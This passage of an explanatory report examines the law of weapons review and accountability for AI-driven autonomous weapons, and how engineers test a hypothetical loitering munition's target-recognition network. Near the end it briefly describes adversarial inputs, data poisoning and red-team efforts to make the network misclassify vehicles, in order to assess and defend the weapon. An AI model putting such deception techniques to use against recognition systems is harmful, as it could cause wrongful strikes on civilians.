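Article 57 also requires commanders to take all feasible steps in choosing weapons and methods to avoid or minimise civilian harm. If a drone with a human pilot could destroy the same tank at less risk to bystanders, they may have to use it. They can compare the two weapons by their error rates without explaining how either works. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Without a video link to the munition, they may not learn of the problem in time. They therefore need to know before launch what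 the munition can detect and whether anyone can call it back.

### After an unlawful strike

Suppose the munition destroys a school bus. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a state is responsible for all acts of its armed forces, and it may owe compensation regardless of what the individuals involved knew. Individual criminal guilt, however, does depend on knowledge. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, while the statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires intent and knowledge.

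An investigator would begin with the conditions set by the legal review, the commander's orders and the munition's log. If the review forbade use over busy roads and the commander ignored that condition, the investigator can assign blame without examining the model's parameters. The same is true if a manufacturer concealed failed tests. In the July 2026 strike on a Ukrainian filling station, the operators had reportedly chosen propane tanks as the target, and a court could judge that choice without understanding the drone's AI.

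Blame is hardest to assign when everybody followed the rules and the network still mistook a bus for an armoured vehicle. The commander could say that nobody had reason to expect the error. A prosecutor might answer that launching a weapon with unknown failure modes near civilians was itself reckless. Neither argument is certain to succeed. Hughes cites another legal scholar, Christopher Ford, who compares a commander unable to control an autonomous system to one who sends out drunk or unstable soldiers. By that comparison, the commander is at fault for deciding to launch.

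An explanation would be most useful at this point, because investigators could use it to find out whether the cause was a shortcut, a damaged camera or something else, and whether other munitions had the same fault. Criminal courts would need it less, because they judge what a person knew or intended at the time, which a later discovery cannot change. Salmanowitz thinks explanations could also clarify responsibility in advance, because operators who study a weapon's explanations in simulations before deciding which tasks to give it are answerable for that decision.

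### When retraining calls for a new review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons but doesn't specify when a modified weapon becomes new. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS), proposes that states review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets, or what effects it is expected to have.

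Some updates to the munition are easy to classify under this test. A clearer battery display needs no legal review, but adding pickup trucks to the target list does. Trucks usually count as military only because of how they are used, which raises a legal question that did not come up in the first review.

Retraining the network on pictures of tanks in snow is a harder case. The target list and purpose stay the same, but retraining has unpredictable effects, so the network might get better at recognising tanks in snow but worse at recognising tractors in mud. The state has to test the network again to learn whether the change is significant, and a new review would rely on largely the same tests. The first review could set maximum error rates for each vehicle type and setting. Engineers would then rerun all the old tests after each update, add new ones for snow, and send the munition back to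 the lawyers if it exceeded any limit.

Complete reviews take time, and frequent updates can outpace them. If the enemy changes its camouflage during a review, a state that waits for the result may be left with a network that no longer recognises the enemy's tanks, but if it skips the review, it cannot be sure what the new version will attack.

Changing the place of use can also invalidate a review, even if the software stays the same. Tests in open country provide little evidence of how a weapon will perform in a town. For weapons that keep learning during use, the December draft would have states ensure that they cannot significantly change their own mission parameters without human intervention.

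### Is an explanation necessary?

Hughes concludes that fully autonomous weapons should not use deep learning to recognise targets unless the algorithms are explainable and can understand the context of a targeting decision. Hughes accepts that algorithms that do not meet these conditions could comply with the law in some very narrow circumstances, but objects that they may appear to work as intended when they do not, and that reviewers, commanders and operators cannot carry out their duties properly if they cannot tell the difference.

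The radar experiments with blacked-out vehicles support the first part of this argument, although they also exposed the shortcut through testing alone. Hughes's demand for an understanding of context is separate. Even if engineers could fully explain a network that detects only the shape of a bus, the network still could not determine whether soldiers were using the bus.

The opposing view is that statistical evidence of performance is enough. Gunners cannot say exactly where an artillery shell will land, but they know from testing how widely shells scatter, and lawyers accept this as a basis for judging an attack. Wood and Rebera come close to this view for AI. They argue that people with good judgement and minimal knowledge of what a system does can use it responsibly without understanding its inner workings.

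The comparison with artillery works as long as the munition is tested in conditions like those in which it will be used. The scatter of shells follows well-understood physics, so gunners can calculate how it changes with range and wind. Nobody has an equivalent theory to predict how a network's performance will change when it moves from sandstone to woodland. In the US laboratory experiment, the 50 copies of the network were almost equally accurate at a familiar angle, but their accuracy differed more at a steeper one. Statistics can therefore justify using the munition in the conditions in which it was tested. The state needs more tests to use it in other conditions, or some other good reason to believe that the results will carry over.

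Kovite (2019), in *I, Black Box*, challenges the assumption that human decisions are any easier to explain. Kovite, a lawyer at the American Red Cross and an Army reservist, cites an experiment in which students memorised pairs of words. Those who had seen "ocean-moon" were about twice as likely as the others to name Tide when asked for a laundry detergent, but none mentioned the words when explaining why. In another experiment, people chose the more attractive of two photographed women, and the experimenter sometimes secretly switched the pictures. Participants noticed only a quarter of the switches. In the other cases, they readily explained a choice they had not made.

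Soldiers have made lethal mistakes of this kind. In Afghanistan in 2011, American troops who had been attacked every day for a week called in an air strike on what they took to be men building a fighting position, at least one of them with a weapon slung across his back. The people they had seen were girls cutting grass with sickles. Kovite thinks that fear and recent experience distorted what the soldiers saw, and that a well-designed algorithm could have done better. This is a reason to build explainable AI, which Kovite hopes will be easier to correct than people, but it doesn't justify networks that nobody can explain.

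One reply is that courts do not expect soldiers to understand their own minds perfectly. The Lieber Institute article cites an appeal judgment in the war crimes case against the Bosnian Serb leader Radovan Karadžić, in which the judges asked what an attacker could reasonably have believed about the specific target from the information available. Investigators can answer that by comparing what soldiers saw and heard with what they did. They could do something similar for a network if the weapon stored its images and outputs, although the "reasonable belief" would then have to be that of the people who relied on the network.

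Another reply is that people can raise doubts while an attack is under way. Before American forces mistakenly struck a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, killing about 40 civilians by Kovite's account, a crew member on the aircraft asked whether the people outside might be civilians. The person on the ground answered that they were hostile because the Taliban controlled the compound. Kovite rightly uses this exchange as an example of bad human reasoning, but the crew member did notice that something might be wrong, and a better answer could have stopped the attack. Wood and Rebera argue that people can recognise a reason for restraint that no programmer listed in advance. The munition has nobody aboard to do so, and every copy with the same network may make the same mistake.

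Kovite's evidence undermines any demand that a network's decisions be better explained than a soldier's, but a reviewer cannot use it to work out how often the munition will attack a bus. Nobody knows whether an algorithm would have recognised the Afghan girls, because nobody tested one on that scene.

### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC wants a new treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those that are unpredictable. Its position paper defines unpredictable weapons as those whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. The treaty would limit the targets, area and duration of use for all other autonomous weapons, and would allow them only where no civilians are present.

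That definition determines how many deep-learning weapons the ban would cover. If a weapon must be both predictable and explainable, almost any autonomous weapon with a large neural network might be banned. But Gisel, an ICRC official whom Al-Monitor (2026) quoted in August, described unpredictable weapons only as those whose operators "cannot adequately predict, anticipate the effects of the use of force". Under this narrower definition, the hypothetical munition might be allowed over an empty battlefield. The position paper's example of an opaque weapon is one whose functioning changes through machine learning after activation, whereas the munition's network is fixed.

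The ICRC argues that existing law already prohibits some unpredictable autonomous weapons, because a weapon whose effects nobody can control may be indiscriminate by nature. But a ban on the whole category is still a proposal.

### What the UN talks have produced

The expert group works under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts weapons such as blinding lasers. Its December 2025 draft dealt mainly with predicting a weapon's effects. It would have prohibited using a lethal autonomous weapon whose effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires. States were also to make sure people understood the weapon's capabilities and limitations, by testing it, including with realistic simulations, and by training commanders and operators. The draft called for "understandable human-machine interfaces" but did not require the network to be explainable.

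By June 2026 the chair had added that a weapon's critical functions should be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. The July draft of the final report kept this language, according to the ICRC, and called for testing in realistic and variable environments. Neither draft specified what would make an explanation adequate. A map of the image regions that influenced the network might be enough for an engineer, but not for an investigator who wants to know why the weapon attacked a particular bus.

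The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September 2026, after further changes. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) calls the adopted version heavily watered down, so the July wording is not a reliable guide to what states accepted. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the progress made, but considered it a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty.

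The report covers weapons that can identify, select and engage a target, causing loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In a United Nations transcript of the final day, the chair explains that a weapon still fits this description when a person chooses the category of targets, if the system itself decides which objects in that category to attack. The hypothetical munition therefore fits, but a drone that only follows a vehicle its pilot has selected would not, even if it depends on the same kind of network.

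In another article, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Sari warns that the description might also cover separate sensors and software that work with a weapon. If another drone supplied the munition with possible targets, states might have to include that drone in the Article 36 review. Sari doubts that this was clearly intended.

Before the report's adoption, Turkey stated that even the paragraphs that used "must", including the one on legal reviews, applied to each state only to the extent of its existing obligations. It added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data. Agreement on the report therefore gave reviewers no new right to examine a manufacturer's network.

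| Requirement | Legal status in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack | Binding through treaty on parties to Additional Protocol I, and widely accepted as customary law for all states |
| Legal review of new weapons | Binding on parties to the Protocol; disputed as customary law |
| New review after significant retraining | Proposed in the UN drafts; Article 36 may already require it if the change makes the weapon "new" |
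| Testing in realistic and variable environments | Proposed in the UN drafts as a separate requirement |
| Predictable and explainable targeting functions | Proposed in the UN drafts |
| Ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons | Proposed by the ICRC; existing law already prohibits indiscriminate weapons |

The CCW's review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without agreement to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. Løvold writes that in the early hours of the last day, delegates replaced "negotiate" with "elaborate" and removed a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions" after Russian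 objections.

The expert group now has until the end of 2028 to draft an "instrument". States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol. The CCW works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a binding protocol.

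## Why do the usual engineering guarantees fail?

Engineers test a weapon in some of the situations it might meet, then use written requirements, readable designs and known physics to argue that it will also work in the others. They can't rely on most of these for a trained network, so their argument has to rest mainly on the test results, and a realistic number of tests can prove little.

### From requirement to code

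Civil aviation has worked out the usual method in detail. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes it from the manufacturers' side. Engineers start from a written requirement, such as "the missile shall not arm within 200 metres of the launcher". Designers divide it into smaller requirements, programmers write code for each one, and reviewers trace the code back to the requirement it serves. The method assumes that a designer can explain every aspect of the design, according to the *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* from the FAA, the US civil aviation regulator.

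Testers then run the program and record which parts of the code their tests execute, a measure called code coverage. The arming rule has two branches, one for distances below 200 metres and one for the rest, so testers need at least one run for each. A careful tester adds runs at 199 and 201 metres. Anyone can read the rule and see that it treats all distances between 300 and 900 metres the same, so another hundred runs in that range would add almost nothing.

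None of this carries over to a network that recognises armoured vehicles, because the network has no detailed specification and its parameters can't be read and traced back to one. Code coverage becomes useless too. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test case gives 100 percent coverage.

Developers usually replace the missing requirement with a target score, and can easily choose the wrong one. The Department of Defense gives the example of a chemical weapons detector. If the contract rewards the maker for catching every attack, training will heavily penalise missed attacks, and the detector may raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it, even though it meets the specification.

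The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) attributes much of the difficulty to the training data, because they are finite and images of an enemy's equipment in combat are hard to get. Developers therefore cannot be sure that their data represent the battlefield or that they chose a suitable type of network. They can measure both uncertainties only statistically, through extensive testing.

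### Between the test points

Physics lets engineers use test results to predict how an aircraft will behave in untested conditions, as it does with artillery shells. Test pilots fly near the limits of speed and altitude, and aerodynamics justifies concluding that the aircraft is safe between those limits. Engineers also know where to expect trouble, such as near Mach 1, the speed of sound.

Suppose physics guarantees that a shell's miss distance changes by at most 2 metres for each degree of air temperature, and engineers test at every tenth degree. No temperature in the tested range is more than 5 degrees from a tested one, so the miss distance there can differ from a measured value by at most 10 metres. In general, if f is the performance, t the nearest tested condition, and L the fastest rate at which performance can change, then for any untested condition x

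|f(x) − f(t)| ≤ L · |x − t|

For a large recognition network, engineers rarely have a value of L small enough to be useful, because a tiny change in the image can change the answer from "tractor" to "tank". The Department of Defense warns that the standard statistical methods for planning tests assume smooth changes between test points, so they tend to overestimate how predictable a network is. Failures may be scattered throughout the range of conditions instead of at its edges, and testers usually know of no equivalent of Mach 1 to focus on. They may even be unable to repeat a failure, because they cannot recreate every pixel of the scene.

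*Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a study from the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, attributes many of these surprises to a different problem. It gives the hypothetical example of a self-driving car trained where the ground always rises at the edge of the road, at a kerb or a bank. The car appears to detect road edges perfectly until it comes to a cliff and drives off. The testers had misunderstood what the network was doing. It had been responding to rising ground all along, and its behaviour did not change abruptly at the cliff.

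Testing at closer intervals would not have helped if the testers had varied the lighting and the width of the road but never the height of its edge. Aerospace engineers can be confident that speed and altitude determine how an aircraft flies, but people testing a network have no such assurance that their test plan covers the factors that matter. The radar networks, for example, used the ground around a vehicle. For this reason, Porter and colleagues treat unexpectedly good results as a warning too. Commanders can plan around a predictable weakness, but if a network recognises tanks through smoke and nobody can say why, the testers have misunderstood it and their other predictions may be wrong as well.

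The same study compares a landmine with a sentry robot that shoots enemies who come too close. Both make the same kind of decision, but everyone knows that a pressure plate cannot tell a soldier from a child, so armies can write rules for using landmines without testing this. To write rules for the robot, they would have to find out how it distinguishes people.

### How many trials are enough?

Without a theory to connect the test points, testers can still treat the network as a sealed box and count its failures. Take the hypothetical loitering munition, which searches an area for armoured vehicles, and suppose testers show it civilian vehicles in n independent trials. If the true rate of wrongful attacks is p, the chance of seeing none is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 percent:

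(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

After 300 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be as high as 1 in 100. To show that it is below 1 in 1,000, testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure, or about 4,700 with one failure. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug-safety specialists use the same bound for side effects that never appeared in a clinical trial.

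Testers could probably manage 3,000 trials by using stored images instead of flights, but the trials must be independent, and 3,000 frames from one video of one truck are closer to a single trial. The bound also holds only for the mix of conditions that the testers sampled. If only 30 of the 3,000 trials took place in snow, they support an upper bound of only 10 percent on the failure rate in snow. Strictly speaking, testers must also start the count again after each retraining, because failure-free trials of the previous version are weak evidence about the new one.

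Testing every combination of conditions instead would be impractical. The Department of Defense lists ten weather factors, including temperature, cloud, wind, sun angle and visibility. With only three levels of each, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 combinations. At ten test flights a day, flying each combination once would take about 16 years. Adding the eight terrain factors on the same list, from vegetation to snow and ice, brings the total to 3¹⁸, or about 387 million, without counting vehicles or pedestrians. The department estimates billions to trillions of combinations for an autonomous system.

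Part of this testing burden comes from removing the operator. A pilot adjusts to an odd mixture of haze, low sun and burning vehicles, so testers of a piloted aircraft don't have to cover many such combinations. When the machine has to adjust by itself, they must test whether it does so under those conditions.

Test planners have long had ways to reduce the number of combinations they must test. For ten factors with three settings each, fewer than 20 well-chosen tests can include every possible pair of settings. This works well when trouble comes from one factor or from two acting together, as it often does in ordinary engineering. But a neural network may fail only when five factors act together, and the Department of Defense cautions that these methods may not capture the range of a network's behaviour.

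### Two networks with the same score

Even a precise error rate may not show when a network is likely to fail, which is what a commander most needs to know. Two networks could each make mistakes in 1 percent of tests, with Network A making them at random in all conditions and Network B making them only when a low sun shines over snow. Those conditions occur in 1 percent of the tests, and Network B is wrong every time.

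| Error rate (invented figures) | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| All other conditions | 1% | 0% |
| Low sun over snow | 1% | 100% |
| Average over the tests | 1% | 1% |
| Average where half of flights meet low sun over snow | 1% | 50% |

The average weights each condition by how often it occurred in the tests, but those conditions may occur at different frequencies in a winter campaign. Real networks may be much more like B than an engineer used to mechanical parts would expect. The Department of Defense reports that, for many machine-learning methods, departures from the intended behaviour do not follow a predictable statistical distribution. It therefore wants testers to measure average and worst-case performance with different methods. Random trials are suited to measuring average performance, but they are a poor way to find a rare condition in which the network always fails.

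Developers can reduce the worst errors during training if they accept a slightly lower average score. But somebody familiar with the mission has to decide which errors are intolerable. Mistaking one type of tank for another matters little in most operations, whereas mistaking a bus for a tank could kill everyone aboard.

### Failing together

Engineers commonly guard against the failure of a part by fitting a second one. If two sensors each fail independently once in 1,000 flights, both will fail on the same flight only once in a million. A second copy of the same network does not offer this protection, because it will make the same mistake when given the same image.

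*Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), another IDA study, extends this to a whole force. Machines that share a design and training are likely to fail in identical ways, possibly all at once. Suppose ten munitions fly over a convoy of aid trucks, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of mistaking the trucks for armoured vehicles. If the errors were independent, the chance of all ten attacking would be 1 in 10 billion. With identical networks and nearly identical views, it could approach 1 in 10. The expected number of wrongful attacks is one in both cases, so a tester who reports only the average error rate would miss the difference.

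In practice, munitions running the same network may approach from different directions and see somewhat different views, so some may get the answer right. Conventional software can also produce shared errors, and every Patriot battery with the faulty clock software was open to the same one. Human crews share habits and bad information too, but other gunners do not automatically repeat one gunner's misjudgement.

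Shared failure also affects how testers count trials. Flying 100 copies of a munition past the same truck on the same morning gives good evidence about motors and batteries, which vary from one copy to the next, but it is little more than one trial of the network, which is identical in every copy.

### An enemy chooses the conditions

All the statistics so far depend on test conditions matching those in use. Sparrow and colleagues doubt that anyone will know how often an autonomous system will meet each condition, even without an adversary. In war, an adversary has every reason to seek out the conditions in which the weapon performs worst.

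Suppose 3,000 clean trials, drawn at random from the 59,049 weather combinations, have shown that the munition's failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. The munition could still fail every time in up to 59 of those combinations. This hardly matters if the weather occurs by chance, but an enemy who discovers one of these combinations can wait for it, and can often create bad conditions directly with smoke, netting or decoys. Against such an enemy, the relevant number is the failure rate in the worst condition the enemy can find and bring about, which random sampling is not designed to measure.

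An enemy can also exploit the network itself with adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead a trained model. The Department of Defense counts markings and camouflage that would not confuse a human observer as adversarial inputs. It also warns of data poisoning, in which somebody corrupts the training data in ways that developers may overlook. A network can pass every ordinary test and still be vulnerable to both kinds of attack.

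It is hard to write a fixed standard for resistance to deception because an enemy studies captured weapons and changes its methods, and engineers respond with a new version. Porter and colleagues suggest estimating how quickly an adversary can find new weaknesses compared with how quickly engineers can counter them. A weapon that is easy to fool but takes two days to correct might serve an army better than one that is harder to fool but takes a year to correct.

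### People and older weapons

Nobody tests soldiers or conventional missiles exhaustively either. No examiner tests a recruit on every street in every kind of weather. Sparrow and colleagues note that armed forces field explosives after analysis has put the chance of a catastrophic failure below one in a million or one in ten million, although no affordable number of tests could confirm such a figure. By the 3/n rule, confirming the lower rate would take 30 million trials without such a failure.

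Conventional software has never fully met the ideal of proven reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, observed that developers of the most critical software did not usually demonstrate rigorously that it was reliable enough. The reliability required was often near or beyond the limit of what anyone could demonstrate. Requiring exhaustive tests of a network would therefore hold it to a standard that no complex weapon meets.

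Explosives, ordinary software and soldiers cannot be tested exhaustively either, but other knowledge helps make up for the missing tests. Engineers can analyse the physical ways in which an explosive charge might go off by accident and design against each one. Software reviewers have requirements and readable code, however imperfect. Examiners of soldiers have long experience of how people think. A recruit who can recognise a bus in summer will recognise it in snow, so the examiner can safely skip that test. Porter and colleagues describe common sense as a model that people use to predict one another, and warn against assuming that it applies to machines. The FAA likewise tells designers not to treat AI as a person, partly because AI malfunctions differ notably from human ones.

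A learned component can sometimes pass through the normal approval process. Collins Aerospace and the FAA have agreed on how to show that a small neural network meets the existing rules. The network suggests a cruising altitude to the pilot, who can ignore it. The company described the conditions in which the network would operate, its training data and its test results. Bezzecchi and colleagues, one of whom works for Collins, present this as proof that certification is possible, and they have a good case for that network. But a poor altitude suggestion does little harm, and the network replaced a slower conventional algorithm, which presumably gave engineers a correct answer to compare with for any input they chose. No such algorithm exists for recognising a half-hidden tank.

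Aviation authorities have been unwilling to go much further. They grade functions from A, where a failure could destroy the aircraft, to E, where it would not affect safety, and the altitude adviser is a D. A joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE is writing the first international standard for machine learning in aviation. Its draft, summarised in *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), does not cover grades A and B or systems that keep learning in use. The committee was aiming to publish in June 2026, but its web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still lists the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. The grades measure danger to an aircraft and the people aboard, so they do not apply directly to a munition. On any comparable scale, though, a network that decides which vehicle to destroy would belong in the equivalent of A or B, for which the committee has not yet agreed on any guidance.

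## How are these weapons tested before use?

Testers begin by running the neural network alone on stored images, then add the rest of the weapon in steps, through simulated flights, partly simulated flights, real flights, and exercises in which soldiers use it. Early tests leave out much of the real world but are cheap enough to cover thousands of situations. An armed force can afford only a few dozen of the late tests, which leave out very little. The Department of Defense compares this stepwise testing with that of an aircraft's flight controls, which engineers test as a subsystem and then again in the complete aircraft. It also notes that when a machine acts without human control, responsibility for safety shifts from the user to those who design, develop and test it.

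The hypothetical loitering munition from the legal example, which searches an area for armoured vehicles, can illustrate the whole test sequence. The test figures below are invented. In practice the stages overlap, because developers keep retraining the network while others build the weapon. The Department of Defense therefore wants testers involved from the start of development.

### Setting the operating envelope

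The operating envelope is the range of conditions for which an armed force tests and approves a weapon. For the munition, it might be open farmland, by day or night, between −10 and 35 degrees, with no falling snow and with vehicles 300 to 2,000 metres away. Testers must be able to measure each limit, and operators must be able to check it before launch. Testers might therefore define "open farmland" as fewer than five buildings per square kilometre. "Vehicles without heavy camouflage" would be an unsuitable limit, because operators can't know how the enemy has camouflaged its vehicles until the munition finds them. According to the Department of Defense, requirements for autonomous systems are often too broad, too narrow, inconsistent or untestable.

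The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), an order on AI, distinguishes reliability from robustness, which testers have to measure separately. Reliability means performing as required under given conditions. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, including some outside the intended ones. Tests within the intended conditions measure only reliability. Since a munition can drift out of those conditions, for example into a snow shower, testers also need trials just beyond them to learn whether the network gets gradually worse there or fails at once.

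An envelope can list only the conditions that somebody thought of. If the network depends on the type of grass around a vehicle, and the envelope doesn't mention grass, every later stage may miss the problem.

### Checking the images

Testers then examine the images. The Department of Defense wants to know how often data match the truth on the ground and whether the remaining error is tolerable for the purpose. Suppose ten of 1,000 test images labelled "civilian" show armoured vehicles. A perfect network would classify those ten as armoured and appear to have a false-alarm rate of 1 percent. Testers using these labels could not confirm any rate much lower than that. The most reliable labels come from test ranges where the testers parked the vehicles themselves, but those images do not show the battlefield.

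Training and test images should come from different places and days. Splitting the images at random can put near-duplicates in both sets, as probably happened with the ATRNet-STAR radar images. Testers should also keep some images from the developer. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the network, each of which would recognise 95 percent of armoured vehicles in the long run, and keeps the one that scores best on 500 test images. If the versions make independent errors, the winner will score nearly 97 percent by luck. Retesting it on the images kept from the developer would remove that advantage.

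These checks of the training data can show that a network could have learned a shortcut. If every picture of a tank comes from one sandy range and every picture of a tractor comes from a farm, the network could have learned to tell sand from soil instead of tanks from tractors. Testers have to test the network itself to find out whether it did.

### Measuring the network alone

The basic tool is the confusion matrix, a table that sets the correct answers against the network's answers. For 1,000 armoured and 1,000 civilian vehicles, the munition's network might give this result:

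| Test set | Network answers "armoured" | Network answers "civilian" |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 armoured vehicles | 950 | 50 |
| 1,000 civilian vehicles | 10 | 990 |

The network is right 1,940 times out of 2,000, an accuracy of 97 percent. When it labels a vehicle "armoured", it is right 950 times out of 960, or 99 percent. Engineers call this second figure precision. For a weapon that attacks every vehicle its network labels armoured, precision is the share of attacks aimed at the right kind of vehicle.

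Test sets often contain as many targets as non-targets because developers want enough examples of both. Real areas seldom do. In a region with 10,000 vehicles, of which 100 are armoured, the same network with the same error rates would produce a very different table:

| Region | Network answers "armoured" | Network answers "civilian" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 armoured vehicles | 95 | 5 |
| 9,900 civilian vehicles | 99 | 9,801 |

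Accuracy has risen to almost 99 percent, but precision has fallen to 49 percent, so more than half of the vehicles the munition would attack are civilian. A program that labeled every vehicle civilian would be right for 9,900 of the 10,000 vehicles, making it more accurate than the network, but it would find no tanks. A buyer who sees only an accuracy figure therefore learns almost nothing about the danger to civilians.

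To raise its precision to 95 percent in this region while still finding 95 tanks, the network could wrongly flag only 5 of the 9,900 civilian vehicles. This false-alarm rate of 0.05 percent is a twentieth of the measured rate, and confirming it would take about 6,000 independent trials without an error.

Engineers can also reduce false alarms by raising the confidence score the network must reach before it classifies a vehicle as armoured. With a stricter threshold, the munition might find 80 of the 100 tanks and wrongly flag 10 civilian vehicles, which gives a precision of 89 percent. It would then flag 89 fewer civilian vehicles than before but miss 15 more tanks. Testers can calculate this trade-off for every possible threshold, but commanders and lawyers have to decide which one is acceptable.

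The score also needs testing. A score of 0.9 does not necessarily mean a 90 percent chance of being right, so testers collect all the answers with scores near 0.9 and count how many were correct. If only 70 percent were, anyone who set the threshold at 0.9 expecting one error in ten will get three in ten. Even a score that matches the results on the test set will be too high where tanks are rarer than in that set, for the same reason that precision fell.

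### Images without answers

Armed forces may have thousands of drone images from enemy territory but nobody who can go there to check what vehicles they show. Metamorphic testing can make some use of these images. Testers change an image in a way that should have a known effect on the network's answer, then check whether it does. A tank in a thermal image is still a tank if the image is mirrored, so the network should give the same answer for both versions.

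Testers can find a minimum error rate for a network without knowing what any of the vehicles are. Suppose they mirror 10,000 unlabelled images and the network's answer changes in 400 cases. At least one answer in each of those pairs must be wrong, because the vehicle cannot be both armoured and civilian. The network has therefore made at least 400 errors in 20,000 answers, an error rate of at least 2 percent.

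Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, because a network that called every tractor a tank, mirrored or not, would pass perfectly. Testers must also choose changes that produce images the sensor could have taken. Shadows in a radar image fall away from the radar, so mirroring the image in the wrong direction makes it physically impossible.

Metamorphic testing is well suited to investigating suspected shortcuts. Testers can cut a vehicle out of one scene, place it on different ground and check whether the network's label changes. If the network labels tractors as tanks only when they are on sand, it is using the ground. As with the blacked-out radar images, testers must first suspect that the network relies on the ground, and clumsy editing can itself cause errors.

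All these measurements concern single images, but the munition films a vehicle for several seconds before it attacks. Suppose the network examines ten images of a bus and has a 1 percent chance of getting each one wrong. If one wrong answer can trigger an attack and the errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful attack is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10 percent. If the ten images are nearly identical, the chance stays close to 1 percent. Requiring all ten answers to agree would nearly eliminate wrongful attacks if the errors are independent, but would barely reduce them if the images are nearly identical. Testers cannot tell from the confusion matrix which case applies, so they have to test the network together with the software that tracks the vehicle and decides when to strike.

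### Simulated flights

Testers can use a simulator to fly the munition over a village at dusk as often as they like without endangering anybody. The Department of Defense requires verification, validation and accreditation of any simulation that supports its decisions. Verification checks that the program does what its designers intended, and validation checks that its results match reality closely enough. An official then accredits the simulation, which means accepting it for a specific use. A simulator that is good enough for studying the munition's flight path may be useless for testing its neural network if the simulated thermal images are cleaner than real ones.

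Even when simulated images look real to a person, sensor noise or blurred edges that no human viewer would notice can affect the network's output. Testers should therefore recreate scenes they have already filmed and compare the network's outputs for the recreated and filmed versions of each scene.

Even in simulation, testers can't try everything. They therefore design experiments, often with pairwise coverage, the method of including every pair of settings in a few well-chosen tests. For time of day, ground and camouflage, with two settings each, there are eight combinations, but these four cover every pair:

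| Time | Ground | Camouflage net | Tanks recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day | Grass | No | 95% |
| Day | Snow | Yes | 60% |
| Night | Grass | Yes | 60% |
| Night | Snow | No | 95% |

Two explanations fit these results equally well. Either a net lowers the network's score by 35 points while time and ground make no difference, or nets don't matter and the network has trouble with snow by day and grass by night, perhaps because the vehicle stands out less from its background in both cases. For a mechanical sensor, the first explanation would usually be right, and engineers normally dismiss the second kind because they know that simple effects are much more common than odd combinations. They have less reason to assume this about a trained network, so they need some of the other four tests to decide between the explanations.

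Testers can also use earlier results to choose the next test. Suppose the network recognises a tank at 2,000 metres but not at 3,000. A search program tests it at 2,500 metres, then keeps testing the midpoint of whichever half contains the change. This locates the boundary to within 10 metres in seven tests, whereas testing at 10-metre intervals would take about a hundred. With several factors, such as distance, haze and the angle of the sun, the program searches for the places where a small change turns success into failure and concentrates its tests there. This method would suit the compact thermal-image network, which did very well up to 2.5 kilometres but very badly at 3.

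This search assumes that there is only one boundary. If the network also fails in a narrow band around 1,400 metres, halving the distance between 2,000 and 3,000 will never reveal it, so testers should add random points elsewhere. They also can't treat the share of failures in such a search as an error rate. A program that searches for failures may find them in 300 of 1,000 tests, even if they are very rare in ordinary flights.

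### Playing the enemy

In adversarial testing, a separate team tries to make the munition fail. The team may add smoke, netting or decoys to the scene, or edit images directly to find the smallest change that reverses the network's classification. It is much more effective with access to the network's parameters, because it can then calculate which changes will disrupt the network most. Giving the team this access is realistic, since an enemy who has captured a munition may have it too.

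It is useful to know how much time, knowledge and material the team needed. If two people hid a tank with an ordinary net in an afternoon, the enemy will probably manage it too, but a weakness may matter less if six specialists took three months to find a method that works from only one angle. Changes that fool the network in stored images also need to be tried outdoors, where distance, heat and movement may stop them from working.

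If a team tries to trick the weapon and fails, that is weaker evidence of reliability than a run of random trials without errors. Random trials support an upper bound on the error rate for the conditions sampled, but there is no comparable bound for tricks the team did not think of.

### Partly simulated flights

Testers can combine real and simulated elements in what armed forces call live, virtual and constructive testing. "Live" means real people using real equipment, "virtual" means real people using simulated equipment, and "constructive" means both are simulated. For example, a munition might fly without a warhead over an empty range while a computer inserts a convoy of buses into its thermal images.

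Testers can run the network on the munition's own computer and expose it to vibration and delays. For example, the processor might heat up after 20 minutes and examine fewer images per second, leaving the network less time to correct a wrong answer. Testers would be unlikely to find this problem by running stored images on an office computer. They can also simulate scenes too dangerous to stage, such as people running beside a target.

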